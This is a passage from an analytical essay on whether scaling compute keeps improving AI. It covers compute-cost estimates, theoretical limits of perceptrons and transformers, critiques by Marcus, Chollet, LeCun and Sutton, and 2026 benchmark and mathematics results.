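The economist Neil Thompson and several colleagues estimated the cost of future progress before the largest sums had been spent. Their paper, *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020), drew on 1,058 research papers on tasks such as classifying photographs, answering questions and translating.

Theory sets a minimum on the compute needed to reduce error. Deep networks work well when they have more parameters than training examples, so the parameters have to grow along with the examples. Training compute is proportional to the product of the two, so it grows at least as the square of the number of examples. According to statistical theory, error falls at best as one over the square root of the number of examples. Halving the error therefore takes at least 4 times the examples and 16 times the compute.

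In practice, compute on ImageNet grew as roughly the ninth power of performance, so halving the error takes about 500 times the compute. This estimate is loose, with a margin of error from 130 to 15,000 times, and differences in compute explained only 43% of the variation between models. For question answering, halving the error takes about 200 times the compute. For object detection and translation, the power was around 50, so halving the error by adding compute is hopeless.

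The paper also looked at where the growth had come from. AlexNet trained on 2 chips, but in 2019 a leading image network trained on about 1,000 for roughly as long. Buying more machines raises the cost about as fast as it raises the compute, so continuing to grow this way would be expensive.

Thompson and colleagues then projected the computation and money needed to reach specific error rates. Cutting the ImageNet error from 11.5% to 5% would take 10^28 FLOP and $100 billion, even on the more optimistic of their two curves. Cutting the error on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage, from 4.6% to 2% would take 10^24 FLOP and $10 million on the same curve, or 10^32 FLOP and a quadrillion dollars on the less optimistic one. They used the larger sums to show how much more efficient the methods would have to become, and did not expect anyone to pay them.

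The paper was too pessimistic about how much people would be willing to spend. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by the usual rough estimate, 20 times what the optimistic curve gave for the SQuAD target. At the paper's rate of dollars per FLOP, that run would cost $200 million. The ImageNet figure is still 500 times larger than GPT-4's compute, so this doesn't show that the curve was wrong.

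The paper also estimated the cost of each test separately, as if each needed its own network. A language model spreads the cost of one training run over translation, question answering, programming and its other uses, so a sum that would be absurd for a few points on a single test may be reasonable for a general system. A study of single-purpose networks could not capture this economic benefit of breadth. The paper was right that progress would need better methods, though it estimated from the ImageNet record that three years of improvement in methods was worth a tenfold increase in compute. Epoch AI later estimated a threefold gain per year for language models, which comes to 27-fold over three years.

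The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, later projected how often AI-written programs would pass their tests as the computing budget grew. The last column follows from CSET's figures.

| Computing budget | Programs that pass | Cost of each added percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | about 65% | |
| $100 million | about 75% | $9 million |
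| $1 billion | about 80% | $180 million |
| $1 trillion | about 90% | $100 billion |

When CSET published these numbers, the best results had already passed them without a trillion-dollar model, because people had found more inventive ways of using existing models. CSET took this as a sign that ingenuity can do more than large-scale investment. A newer result supports the same conclusion. According to PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a Korean summary of the investor Nathan Benaich's annual report on AI, the model GLM-5.1 solved 52.5% of 100 software repair tasks with one set-up and 65.5% with another. The model's parameters were the same in both, and only the tools, the information it received and the feedback on its attempts changed. This gain is larger than the one CSET projected from a tenfold increase in budget, although the tests differ, so the points are not directly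 comparable.

This counts against the idea that only larger training runs bring progress, and also against using a curve for training runs to predict where progress will stop. CSET itself raised the possibility that a small improvement could "unlock" a valuable or dangerous ability. If a program writes code that fails one time in five, somebody has to check all of it, and the saving may be slight. A company may let the program run unattended if its code fails only one time in a thousand. The last few percentage points of reliability can then be worth more than all the earlier ones, although no scaling law shows where such thresholds lie.

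CSET also saw early signs that shrinking returns were discouraging companies. The growth of compute in the largest models seemed to be slowing, and developers were downloading medium-sized models even when larger ones were free. The first of these signs no longer holds. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were committing a further $500 billion to chips and data centres, which brought the industry's total to more than a trillion dollars.

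### Small models that beat large ones

Dubach was writing about Sara Hooker's essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, which centres on the preference for smaller models. Hooker, a former head of the research laboratory Cohere Labs, had asked in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) whether bigger is always better. In the essay, she argues that it is not, and that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters. Hooker also plotted two years of entries to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models, and found that small models were systematically overtaking large ones.

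The examples are real, but they support a narrower conclusion than the title suggests. Parameters are only one factor in training compute. An 8-billion-parameter network trained on 22 times as much text as a 180-billion-parameter one uses as much compute, and the Chinchilla experiment had already shown that the largest models of that period had been trained on too little text. The winning model in each pair is also the newer one, which is good evidence that data and methods improved. A small model beating a large one built with the same data and methods would be evidence against scale, but these pairs do not test that.

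The essay's second argument, which is harder to answer, is that scaling laws reliably predict pretraining loss but not how well a model will do on actual tasks. A company that spends a billion dollars on a model can know the model's pretraining loss in advance and still be unsure what the model will be able to do.

Hooker's view has since gained some institutional support. Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Its third report came out on 10 November 2026. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists as its first main conclusion that scaling produced the main advances of the past five years but is now "running into data and compute constraints", which is moving the frontier towards reasoning and the computing power that models use while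 answering. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, reports the panel's reasons, which are that new high-quality data is running short and compute for the leading models costs too much. The panel expects smarter algorithms and smaller models to matter more. Hooker was one of its 12 members, so the report is not entirely independent support for the essay.

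The panel's conclusion rests mainly on the limited supply of data and affordable compute. Running short of these inputs is a different problem from getting poor returns on them, although either could end the growth. Computing power also remains central when effort moves from pretraining to reasoning, because models that reason at length use a great deal of it. The conclusion therefore applies mainly to pretraining, and much less to compute in general.

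The report's panel is more pessimistic about money, writing that "AI is not yet paying its way" because neither economic statistics nor companies' returns show the benefit. However, PyTorchKR puts the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by late summer. Customers were clearly paying for the newer models, though these figures don't measure profit or the effect on the wider economy.

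Progress in 2026 counts strongly against a general slowdown. According to the same Korean summary, tests in mathematics, science and coding that were meant to last for years reached their ceilings within months. AI100's own conclusions include that the pace of the past five years was unprecedented and that, if it continues, the next five should surprise us as much. This evidence doesn't show how much of the progress came from pretraining, because the systems tested had also gone through later training and could reason at length.

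### How the choice of measure decides the answer

People who argue about diminishing returns often mean different things by the phrase. It can mean that gains follow the known power law, in which case returns have been diminishing since the first scaling experiment, or that gains fall short of it. *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, a short note on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, proposes reserving the phrase for a shortfall, which would mean the scaling laws had stopped working. Ord, Thompson and CSET all extrapolate known curves, so their arguments are about how much it costs to stay on those curves, and they offer no evidence that models have fallen below them.

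How ability is measured also matters. Suppose every task in a test takes 100 steps, one mistake spoils the result, and each step has the same, independent chance of a mistake. A model that errs on 1% of steps will complete 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the tasks. Fogelson and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to link loss to test scores. In their account, when errors are rare, halving the error rate requires halving the reducible loss, which takes about 90 times the compute. Each further halving would take about 90 times as much compute again.

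| Errors per step | Score on the 100-step test | Length of task it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2% | 17 steps |
| 2% | 13% | 34 steps |
| 1% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 0.5% | 61% | 138 steps |
| 0.25% | 78% | 277 steps |
| 0.125% | 88% | 554 steps |
| 0.0625% | 94% | 1,109 steps |

The test score rises slowly, then leaps, then stalls, even though the error rate halves and the length of task doubles each time. A flattening score is therefore weak evidence that ability has stopped growing, since no score can go above 100%. Similarly, in CSET's projection, the gain from each tenfold increase in budget falls from 10 percentage points to about 3, but each increase after the first still removes about a fifth of the remaining failures.

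Even so, going from 99% reliability to 99.9% means cutting errors tenfold, which on the same assumptions takes about 3 million times the compute. Those assumptions are probably too pessimistic, because they treat the steps as independent, while real models can correct earlier mistakes.

Fogelson and colleagues, including Neil Thompson from the 2020 paper, apply the point to competition between rich and poor developers. One developer spends more on compute every year, while the other has a fixed budget and benefits only from better chips and methods, which reach everyone. The researchers prove that whether the gap between the two closes in the long run depends on the measure used to compare their models. If the measure has an upper limit, the gap always closes, because both models end up close to the limit. The researchers call such measures "meek" and those on which a gap remains "mighty".

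In a hypothetical case, two developers start with the same effective compute, which then grows fourfold a year for the poorer one and sixteenfold for the richer one. With the Chinchilla exponents, the difference between their reducible losses reaches a quarter of the starting loss after three years, then shrinks to about a tenth after ten years and about a seventieth after twenty. But the ratio of the two losses keeps growing. The poorer developer's reducible loss is about twice the richer one's after three years, 8 times after ten and 71 times after twenty. The richer developer's extra spending has by then gained it little if absolute error is what matters, but its lead has grown every year if the measure is how rarely the model fails.

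When a measure has no upper limit and grows steadily, the gap between the two developers eventually closes if the measure rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Otherwise some gap remains. In this example, the logarithm of each developer's effective compute grows by a fixed amount a year, and by twice as much for the richer one, so the gap keeps widening on a measure that follows the logarithm. On a measure that follows the logarithm of the logarithm, the gap stays constant, because taking the logarithm again turns the constant ratio of two into a constant difference.

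In chess, the value of more computing power depends on the opponent. Engines can keep improving against one another for a very long time, and the one with more computing power keeps its lead. That lead makes no difference against human champions, because an engine on a cheap phone already beats them. The paper's other example is two software engineers. One checks an AI's work every few hours and wants each piece to be right, so a cheap model will eventually serve as well as an expensive one. The other wants to hand over the longest possible job and will always have a use for the larger model.

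The advantage that more compute gives in breadth seems partly temporary and partly lasting. A model either can or can't do a given kind of task, such as translating a letter well enough to send, so models with less compute eventually catch up on it. But there may be no end to the kinds of task, in which case the models with the most compute could keep being the first to do new ones.

These results describe the long run, and the gap on a meek measure widens, possibly for many years, before it narrows. The mathematics also assumes that improvements in methods reach everyone, but leading companies increasingly have reason to keep theirs secret. Secrecy would delay the catching up, though Fogelson and colleagues show that it would not prevent it as long as some shared progress continues.

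## The case that more computing power leaves some abilities out of reach

Fogelson and colleagues assume in their mathematics that a developer who keeps adding effective compute will eventually reach any level of ability. People who hold the third view think some abilities will stay out of reach however much compute is added, because networks of the present kind lack something other than computing power.

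The view combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that a network of a given design cannot compute certain things, whatever values its parameters take. This is a mathematical claim, which a proof can settle. The second is that current designs lack some ability, such as the ability to go on learning after training ends. The third is that a network cannot learn from text what nobody has written down. The other two consist of predictions, several of which had been tested by December 2026.

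### What a perceptron cannot compute

The proof that hastened the retreat from perceptrons appeared in 1969 in *Perceptrons*, a book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT. In the simplest case, a perceptron has two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1. It multiplies them by weights a and b and switches on if ax + by is greater than a threshold t. Suppose it should switch on when exactly one input is 1, a rule called exclusive or, or XOR. The weights then have to meet four conditions:

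| x | y | Wanted output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | off | 0 ≤ t |
| 1 | 0 | on | a > t |
| 0 | 1 | on | b > t |
| 1 | 1 | off | a + b ≤ t |

Adding the two middle conditions gives a + b > 2t. Since t is at least zero, 2t is at least t, so a + b > t, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so a faster computer could not find any.

Rosenblatt's machine also had a layer of fixed detectors in front of the adjustable weights, and the book's general results cover that design. To tell whether a picture has an odd number of black dots, which is XOR with more inputs, the machine needs at least one detector that looks at every dot. To tell whether a figure is in one piece, it needs detectors that look at more and more dots as the picture grows. Adding detectors doesn't help if each one looks at only a few dots.

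An extra layer lets the network compute XOR. This layer has two units, which sit between the inputs and the output. One switches on if x + y > 0.5, so it detects that at least one input is 1. The other switches on if x + y > 1.5, so it detects that both are. The output unit subtracts the "both" signal from the "at least one" signal and switches on if the result is more than 0.5, which happens only when exactly one input is 1.

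This network has three units, and any computer of 1969 could have run it. The field lacked a way to train it, which backpropagation later supplied. Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers added power, but their intuition was that studying them would be sterile, and they asked other researchers to confirm or reject this. That intuition was badly wrong, although their theorems still hold.

### What a transformer cannot do in one pass

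Transformers have the same kind of limit. Each layer can compare all the tokens of a passage at once, but the layers must run one after another. A transformer with 100 layers can therefore do only 100 rounds of work in a single pass, whether the question is short or long.

Given a ball's starting position under one of five cups and a written list of swaps, a network could find where the ball ends up by merging neighbouring swaps in pairs, then merging the results, and so on. A list of 1,000 swaps takes ten rounds of merging, and a list of a million takes 20. The number of rounds grows with the list while the number of layers stays fixed, so some lists will be too long for the network. Adding layers, unlike widening them, allows more rounds. This helps a lot with the cup puzzle, because doubling the depth squares the length of list the network can handle. But no shortcut like merging is known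 for some other problems, such as working out what follows from a long set of if-then rules, where each step may depend on the one before.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) explain in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer that answers immediately after reading can solve only problems in a class called TC0. A circuit can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers of threshold units, which are much like the perceptron's units. Complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, that this class excludes both the cup puzzle and the problem of determining whether a route leads from one point to another in a network of one-way streets. The route problem is related to the connected-figure problem that the perceptron could not solve.

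The remedy is to let the model write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass. In the cup puzzle, the model writes the ball's position after every swap, and each pass then has to deal with only one swap. How much this helps depends on how many steps the model may write for an input of n tokens:

| Steps before answering | What becomes possible |
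|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n (ten for 1,000 tokens) | Hardly anything more |
| About n | The cup puzzle, and anything else that needs only a fixed amount of memory |
| About n² | Finding whether a route exists |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that is a fixed power of n |

A transformer with no limit on its number of steps can do anything a computer can, according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a related result that written steps let a network of constant depth solve serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally more layers.

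These theorems concern what a network could do with some setting of its parameters, and they don't guarantee that training will find that setting. The constructions also use an idealised form of attention. Still, the theorems fit how models have performed in practice fairly well. Merrill and Sabharwal cite a finding that GPT-4's performance on a problem fell as the number of dependent steps grew, and djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, recalls that a few years ago people were mocking leading models for failing to multiply reliably. Models that reason at length before answering have since gone far beyond multiplication.

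As with the perceptron, a change of programming removed a limit that more hardware of the same kind could not have removed. But the change also created a new use for hardware. Written reasoning made some previously impossible problems solvable in a large number of steps, and more computing power can help a model carry out those steps. If finding a route takes n² steps, a map of 1,000 tokens may need about a million, and Merrill and Sabharwal themselves doubted that running a large model for that many steps would be practical.

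### Marcus on reliable generalisation

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks lack the ability to apply rules. *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) describes a small network that learned to copy binary numbers from examples that all ended in 0. People who see 1010 copied as 1010 will copy 1111 as 1111, but the network produced 1110 because it had never been trained to output 1 as the last digit. It had fitted the examples without learning the rule. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), Marcus extended the argument to much larger networks, which do well on inputs similar to their training examples but become unreliable on inputs that differ more. On this argument, more data and computing power widen the range of inputs a network can handle but never produce a rule that holds for all of them. Marcus proposes combining networks with programs that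 manipulate symbols by explicit rules, as algebra does.

Mathematics is a demanding test of this argument because one bad step ruins a proof and the solution to an open problem can't be in the training data. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of Epoch AI's collection of mathematics problems. The best score in July 2025 was about 5%.

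The following month OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company had posed about 4,000 problems to its model, and that 63% of the 372 results were full solutions. The model fully solved about 6% of the problems posed, so most remained out of reach on that attempt. A typical result took about three hours of the computing power available to ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscribers, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. By early December, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole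 period from 1992 to 2025.

AI's successes in mathematics do not seem limited to problems that suit it, such as those it can settle by trying many candidates until it finds a counterexample. Leech and colleagues found that only 21% of OpenAI's results were counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. The Riemann hypothesis is also hard to dismiss as a convenient choice, because people had named it in advance. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky making this point and noting that forecasters a week earlier still expected the proof in 2035. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that a dinner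 companion asked him the evening before the announcement whether the proof was still several years away.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the proof amazing but denies that it refutes the argument. He stresses that a gifted mathematician guided the work for months. It also relied on Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and on a human-written library of more than two million lines of mathematics. Lean works by explicit rules, so Marcus can fairly call the result the work of a hybrid of a neural network and a rule-based system. Few other fields have anything like Lean. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997, a feat of brute force that led to little else.

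The point about hybrids is a good one, but it also partly supports the opposing view, since a general-purpose network wrote the 17.4 million lines of symbols and nobody had to design a new kind of network for the task. The comparison with Deep Blue is much weaker, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas OpenAI's October results ranged over most of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer was stunned to find a favourite technique of his own in two "deeply creative" solutions to very different problems. Whether skill in checkable work carries over to contracts or medicine is a separate question that depends on how the later stages of training work.

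In a bet he offered Elon Musk in 2022, Marcus also predicted that AI in 2029 would still be unable to turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a program can verify. That prediction now looks likely to fail. OpenAI supplied complete Lean versions of 42% of its October results, although these were its model's own proofs, not arbitrary ones from journals. Marcus's 2024 prediction that methods based on verification would help mathematics more than other fields has held up so far.

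De Toffoli and Duede make a different objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof has to give people insight and understanding, and that the AI proofs have not done so. If they are right, mathematicians have gained less than the headlines suggest. But their argument is about what mathematics is for and doesn't identify a kind of problem that networks can't solve.

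### Chollet on learning from few examples

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the software engineer François Chollet argues that most tests measure the wrong thing. With enough practice data, a developer can train a system to be skilled at any known task, so a high score may be weak evidence of intelligence. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it has not met before. If two systems play a game equally well, the one that needed ten rounds of practice is more intelligent by this definition than the one that needed ten million.

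Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI, is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. The rule differs from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising old puzzles is of little use.

For several years the test was the critics' best evidence. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024, despite an enormous increase in training compute. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length, scored 76%, and 88% when it used 172 times as much computing power to answer. The new method raised the score far more than larger pretraining runs had, and more compute then raised it further.

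A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in that year's contest scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the next winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% and that three other teams passed 85%.

Contestants have to run their programs offline on limited hardware, so none of them could win by renting a bigger data centre. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one of the top entries, which scored 87% on the public leaderboard using four modest chips for twelve hours. Separate copies of a language model wrote small programs that might transform the grids correctly and tested them on the examples, and another copy inspected and revised the results. Frieder credits many complementary choices in design, training and use rather than any single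 idea. Good programming seems to have mattered, but the entry also depended on a freely available model with 176 billion parameters, which somebody else had already paid to train.

The puzzles also offer a direct test of Marcus's hybrids. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents a puzzle-solver with no neural network. It scored 13% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each, and combining it with the neural network entry that won in 2025 brought the score to 32%, better than either alone. This supports mixing the two approaches. It gives less support to the idea that people must build the symbolic part by hand, since the 2026 entry that Frieder describes did far better by having a network write the programs.

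### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by experimenting. People can solve every game. The score depends on both whether the player wins and how few actions it needs, which brings the test closer to Chollet's definition.

ARC Prize, which runs the tests, reports in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* that two of the best models of the time scored less than half a percent in May. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* asked whether scores like these revealed something lasting or would matter little once models had better memories, a question that was answered within months. The table combines figures from ARC Prize and Faisal.

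| Model | Standard set-up | Developer's own set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The developer's set-up also keeps the model's earlier reasoning from one move to the next and condenses old material when the record gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) measures the effect of these two changes alone on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the standard set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with both settings on. Its parameters were the same under both set-ups.

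ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores at six levels of reasoning effort. In the standard set-up, where the model had only its notes to rely on, it scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at the maximum. With its earlier reasoning preserved, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level, even with no extra reasoning. Once the model could remember what it had worked out, thinking longer about each move made almost no difference, which suggests that the standard set-up was partly measuring memory. But memory can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.5 by 62 percentage points under the standard set-up, and that gain came from the model itself. The scores can't show how much of the gain was due to more training compute and how much to better training.

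ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than machines even after machines learned to win the games. About 500 members of the public had played the games to set a baseline. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The model also invented a compact notation for the state of each game and the moves it planned. If the ability in question is working out the rules of a small, unfamiliar world from a little experience, language models now have it.

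Chollet's definition also counts what a system knew beforehand, which leaves the critics one reply. GPT-6 Astra needed few actions in each game, but it had already trained on more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, argues that learning from few examples remains unsolved if one sets large language models aside. Vakde trained a small transformer from random starting weights on only about a thousand puzzles, and it scored 44% on the first version of the test and 7% on the second. Faisal mentions a later network of 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, that scored 36% on the second version. Small networks are catching up but are still far behind the winners. A model's prior training won't matter to a company that wants a task done, but scientists still can't explain how a child learns so much from so little.

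ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize's next test, planned for early 2027, will target what the organisers call the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas and not just known ones.

### LeCun on the physical world

Yann LeCun, whose networks read handwritten numbers in the 1980s, holds that language is too limited a source of data. In 2024 he compared the text used to train a large language model, about 10^13 tokens or 2 × 10^13 bytes, with what a child sees. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second, so the child has received about 10^15 bytes, or 50 times as much. The comparison overstates the gap, because one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, and children born blind also learn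 how objects behave. But the underlying point, that people rarely write down what everybody knows from handling things, doesn't depend on the numbers.

In a 2022 interview, LeCun predicted that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because he believed no text explains this. A year later, GPT-4 could answer such questions. Evidently text contains more about the physical world than he supposed, though most of it is implied.

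He also argues that a small chance of error at each token makes a long answer almost certain to go wrong. This is the reasoning behind the 100-step test, and it has the same weakness, because models can notice mistakes and go back, especially when a program like Lean points them out. Even at one uncorrected error per million lines, the Riemann proof would have had about one chance in 36 million of being free of errors.

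LeCun's positive proposal has done better than these objections. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes a network that learns a world model, which predicts in outline what will happen next, including the results of the network's own actions. It doesn't predict every pixel, since most details, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind, are unpredictable and irrelevant. In 2025 his group at Meta released V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of video and then from only 62 hours of robot recordings. In places where they had never operated, robot arms that used it to plan picked up and moved unfamiliar objects in 65 to 80% of attempts.

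That is a lot to get from 62 hours, but people rarely fail at such a task. Meta also tested models on pairs of videos in which one showed a physically impossible event, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. People nearly always identified the impossible one, while most models did little better than guessing. These results date from 2025 and may understate what current models can do, but they are far below the near-perfect scores in mathematics and games. LeCun's claim about physical skill has the best support of the critics' claims about present abilities.

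Driverless cars learned partly in simulation and have carried passengers for years, which makes them the obvious counterexample. Khurram Javed, a former student of Richard Sutton's, replies in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, that large teams of engineers had to build those simulations, compare them with real roads and correct them repeatedly. If every physical skill needs a team like that, more computing power alone will widen the range of skills only slowly.

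### Sutton on learning that stops

Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", an essay that supporters of scale often cite, now doubts that language models are the way forward. In an interview, he calls them "both a positive example and a negative example" of the lesson. They are a positive example because they made enormous amounts of computation useful. But they learn from what people have written, and that supply is finite, so Sutton expects their reliance on human knowledge to hold them back eventually, as it did chess programs with hand-written knowledge.

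Laboratories are trying to extend the supply with synthetic data, generated by programs. Sutton considers this a big mistake because of what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any mind or simulator in it, not least because it contains many other minds. Any system therefore has to rely on rough approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in. A language model can't keep adjusting, because its weights stop changing when training ends. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel adds on Sutton's behalf that most of the compute spent on a language model goes into using it, and the model's parameters learn nothing from that use.

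Sutton also questions whether predicting text is learning about the world. In a 2025 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models have no ground truth, because they don't predict what will happen after they produce text and then get feedback on whether they were right. Patel objected that you can ask a model what a user is likely to reply. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks weakens Sutton's point further, because the model does get feedback on whether its attempt succeeded, though this too happens only during training.

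Letting the weights keep changing is difficult because training a network on a new task can overwrite the parameters that an old task relied on, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Networks can also lose the ability to learn. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on thousands of small tasks in succession, each requiring it to distinguish two kinds of ImageNet picture. Its accuracy was 89% on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. More training made the problem worse. The network continued to learn when they used a modified procedure, continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a small number of little-used units to random values. In the 2026 interview, Sutton says that similar ideas can also cure forgetting, so he too expects the missing abilities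 to come from programming. *The OaK Architecture* (2025), from the Alberta research institute Amii, outlines his plan for a system in which every component learns continually.

The games of ARC-AGI-3 show how far a model can get without any of this. In the entry Frieder describes, no weights changed in response to the test games. The agents tried a few actions at a time and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and scripts worth reusing, which they consulted later. The entry scored 76% on the public leaderboard. With frozen weights and a good enough memory, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. Sutton's strongest claim, that such a system "doesn't learn at all anymore", is therefore wrong if learning means getting better at a task through experience.

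They may still be right about periods much longer than the hours a game lasts, such as a career of several decades. The model has to reread its notes every time it needs them, which takes computing power, and some skills, such as playing the violin, are hard to put in notes. Developers feed recorded experience back into the weights when they train the next version, so in a sense the models learn continually, at intervals of a few months. But people choose which experience to include, and that is the bottleneck that worries Javed. The ARC-AGI-3 scores measure learning only within one game, so they don't show whether a model could grow into a job over several years as a new employee does.

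Ilya Sutskever, one of the builders of AlexNet and later OpenAI's chief scientist, reached a similar position after championing scale for a decade. In a 2025 interview he called the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was now returning to research with much bigger computers. He thought a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything. He compared current models to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorised every technique. He contrasted that student with one who practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career because they generalise better.

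It is hard to say whether events in 2026 supported Sutskever's view. Low scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose partly because of better handling of memory, as someone who expected an age of research might have predicted. Yet networks of the existing kind, trained in broadly the same way as before, also went from contest problems to the Riemann hypothesis in about sixteen months, which is more progress than his comparison with the overtrained student would suggest. Increasing compute a hundredfold without changing the method would settle the question, but nobody has run that experiment. Sutskever estimated that a system that learns as efficiently as a person was 5 to 20 years away, a range that begins in 2030.

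## Whether better prediction brings wider abilities

By the end of 2026, networks had gained several abilities that critics had expected them to lack, but this doesn't show that lower loss produced those abilities. The old argument that more computing power will broaden what networks can do depends on that link, because computing power reliably lowers loss, while people buy models for their abilities. Until November 2026, outsiders could hardly check the link for the leading models because companies kept their loss figures secret.

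### OpenAI's loss figures

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's base models, which are networks that have finished pretraining but had no further training. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). OpenAI measured all of them on one fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data.

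The table combines the loss figures in Aubard's *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (2026) with the abilities that Pachocki links to them. The abilities come from Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* (2026) and overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The second column, calculated from the loss, gives the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model assigned to the correct next token.

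| Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Model or ability |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4; reasoning in written steps becomes productive |
| Below 0.8 | Over 45% | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% | Further transformative abilities expected, of unknown kinds |

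These losses are much lower than those in the Chinchilla formula because code is more predictable than ordinary text. Small differences between models compound over a passage. A fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 makes a model about 3 million times as likely to reproduce a typical passage of 100 tokens exactly. A small fall in average error could therefore matter a great deal for work with many dependent steps, such as a proof.

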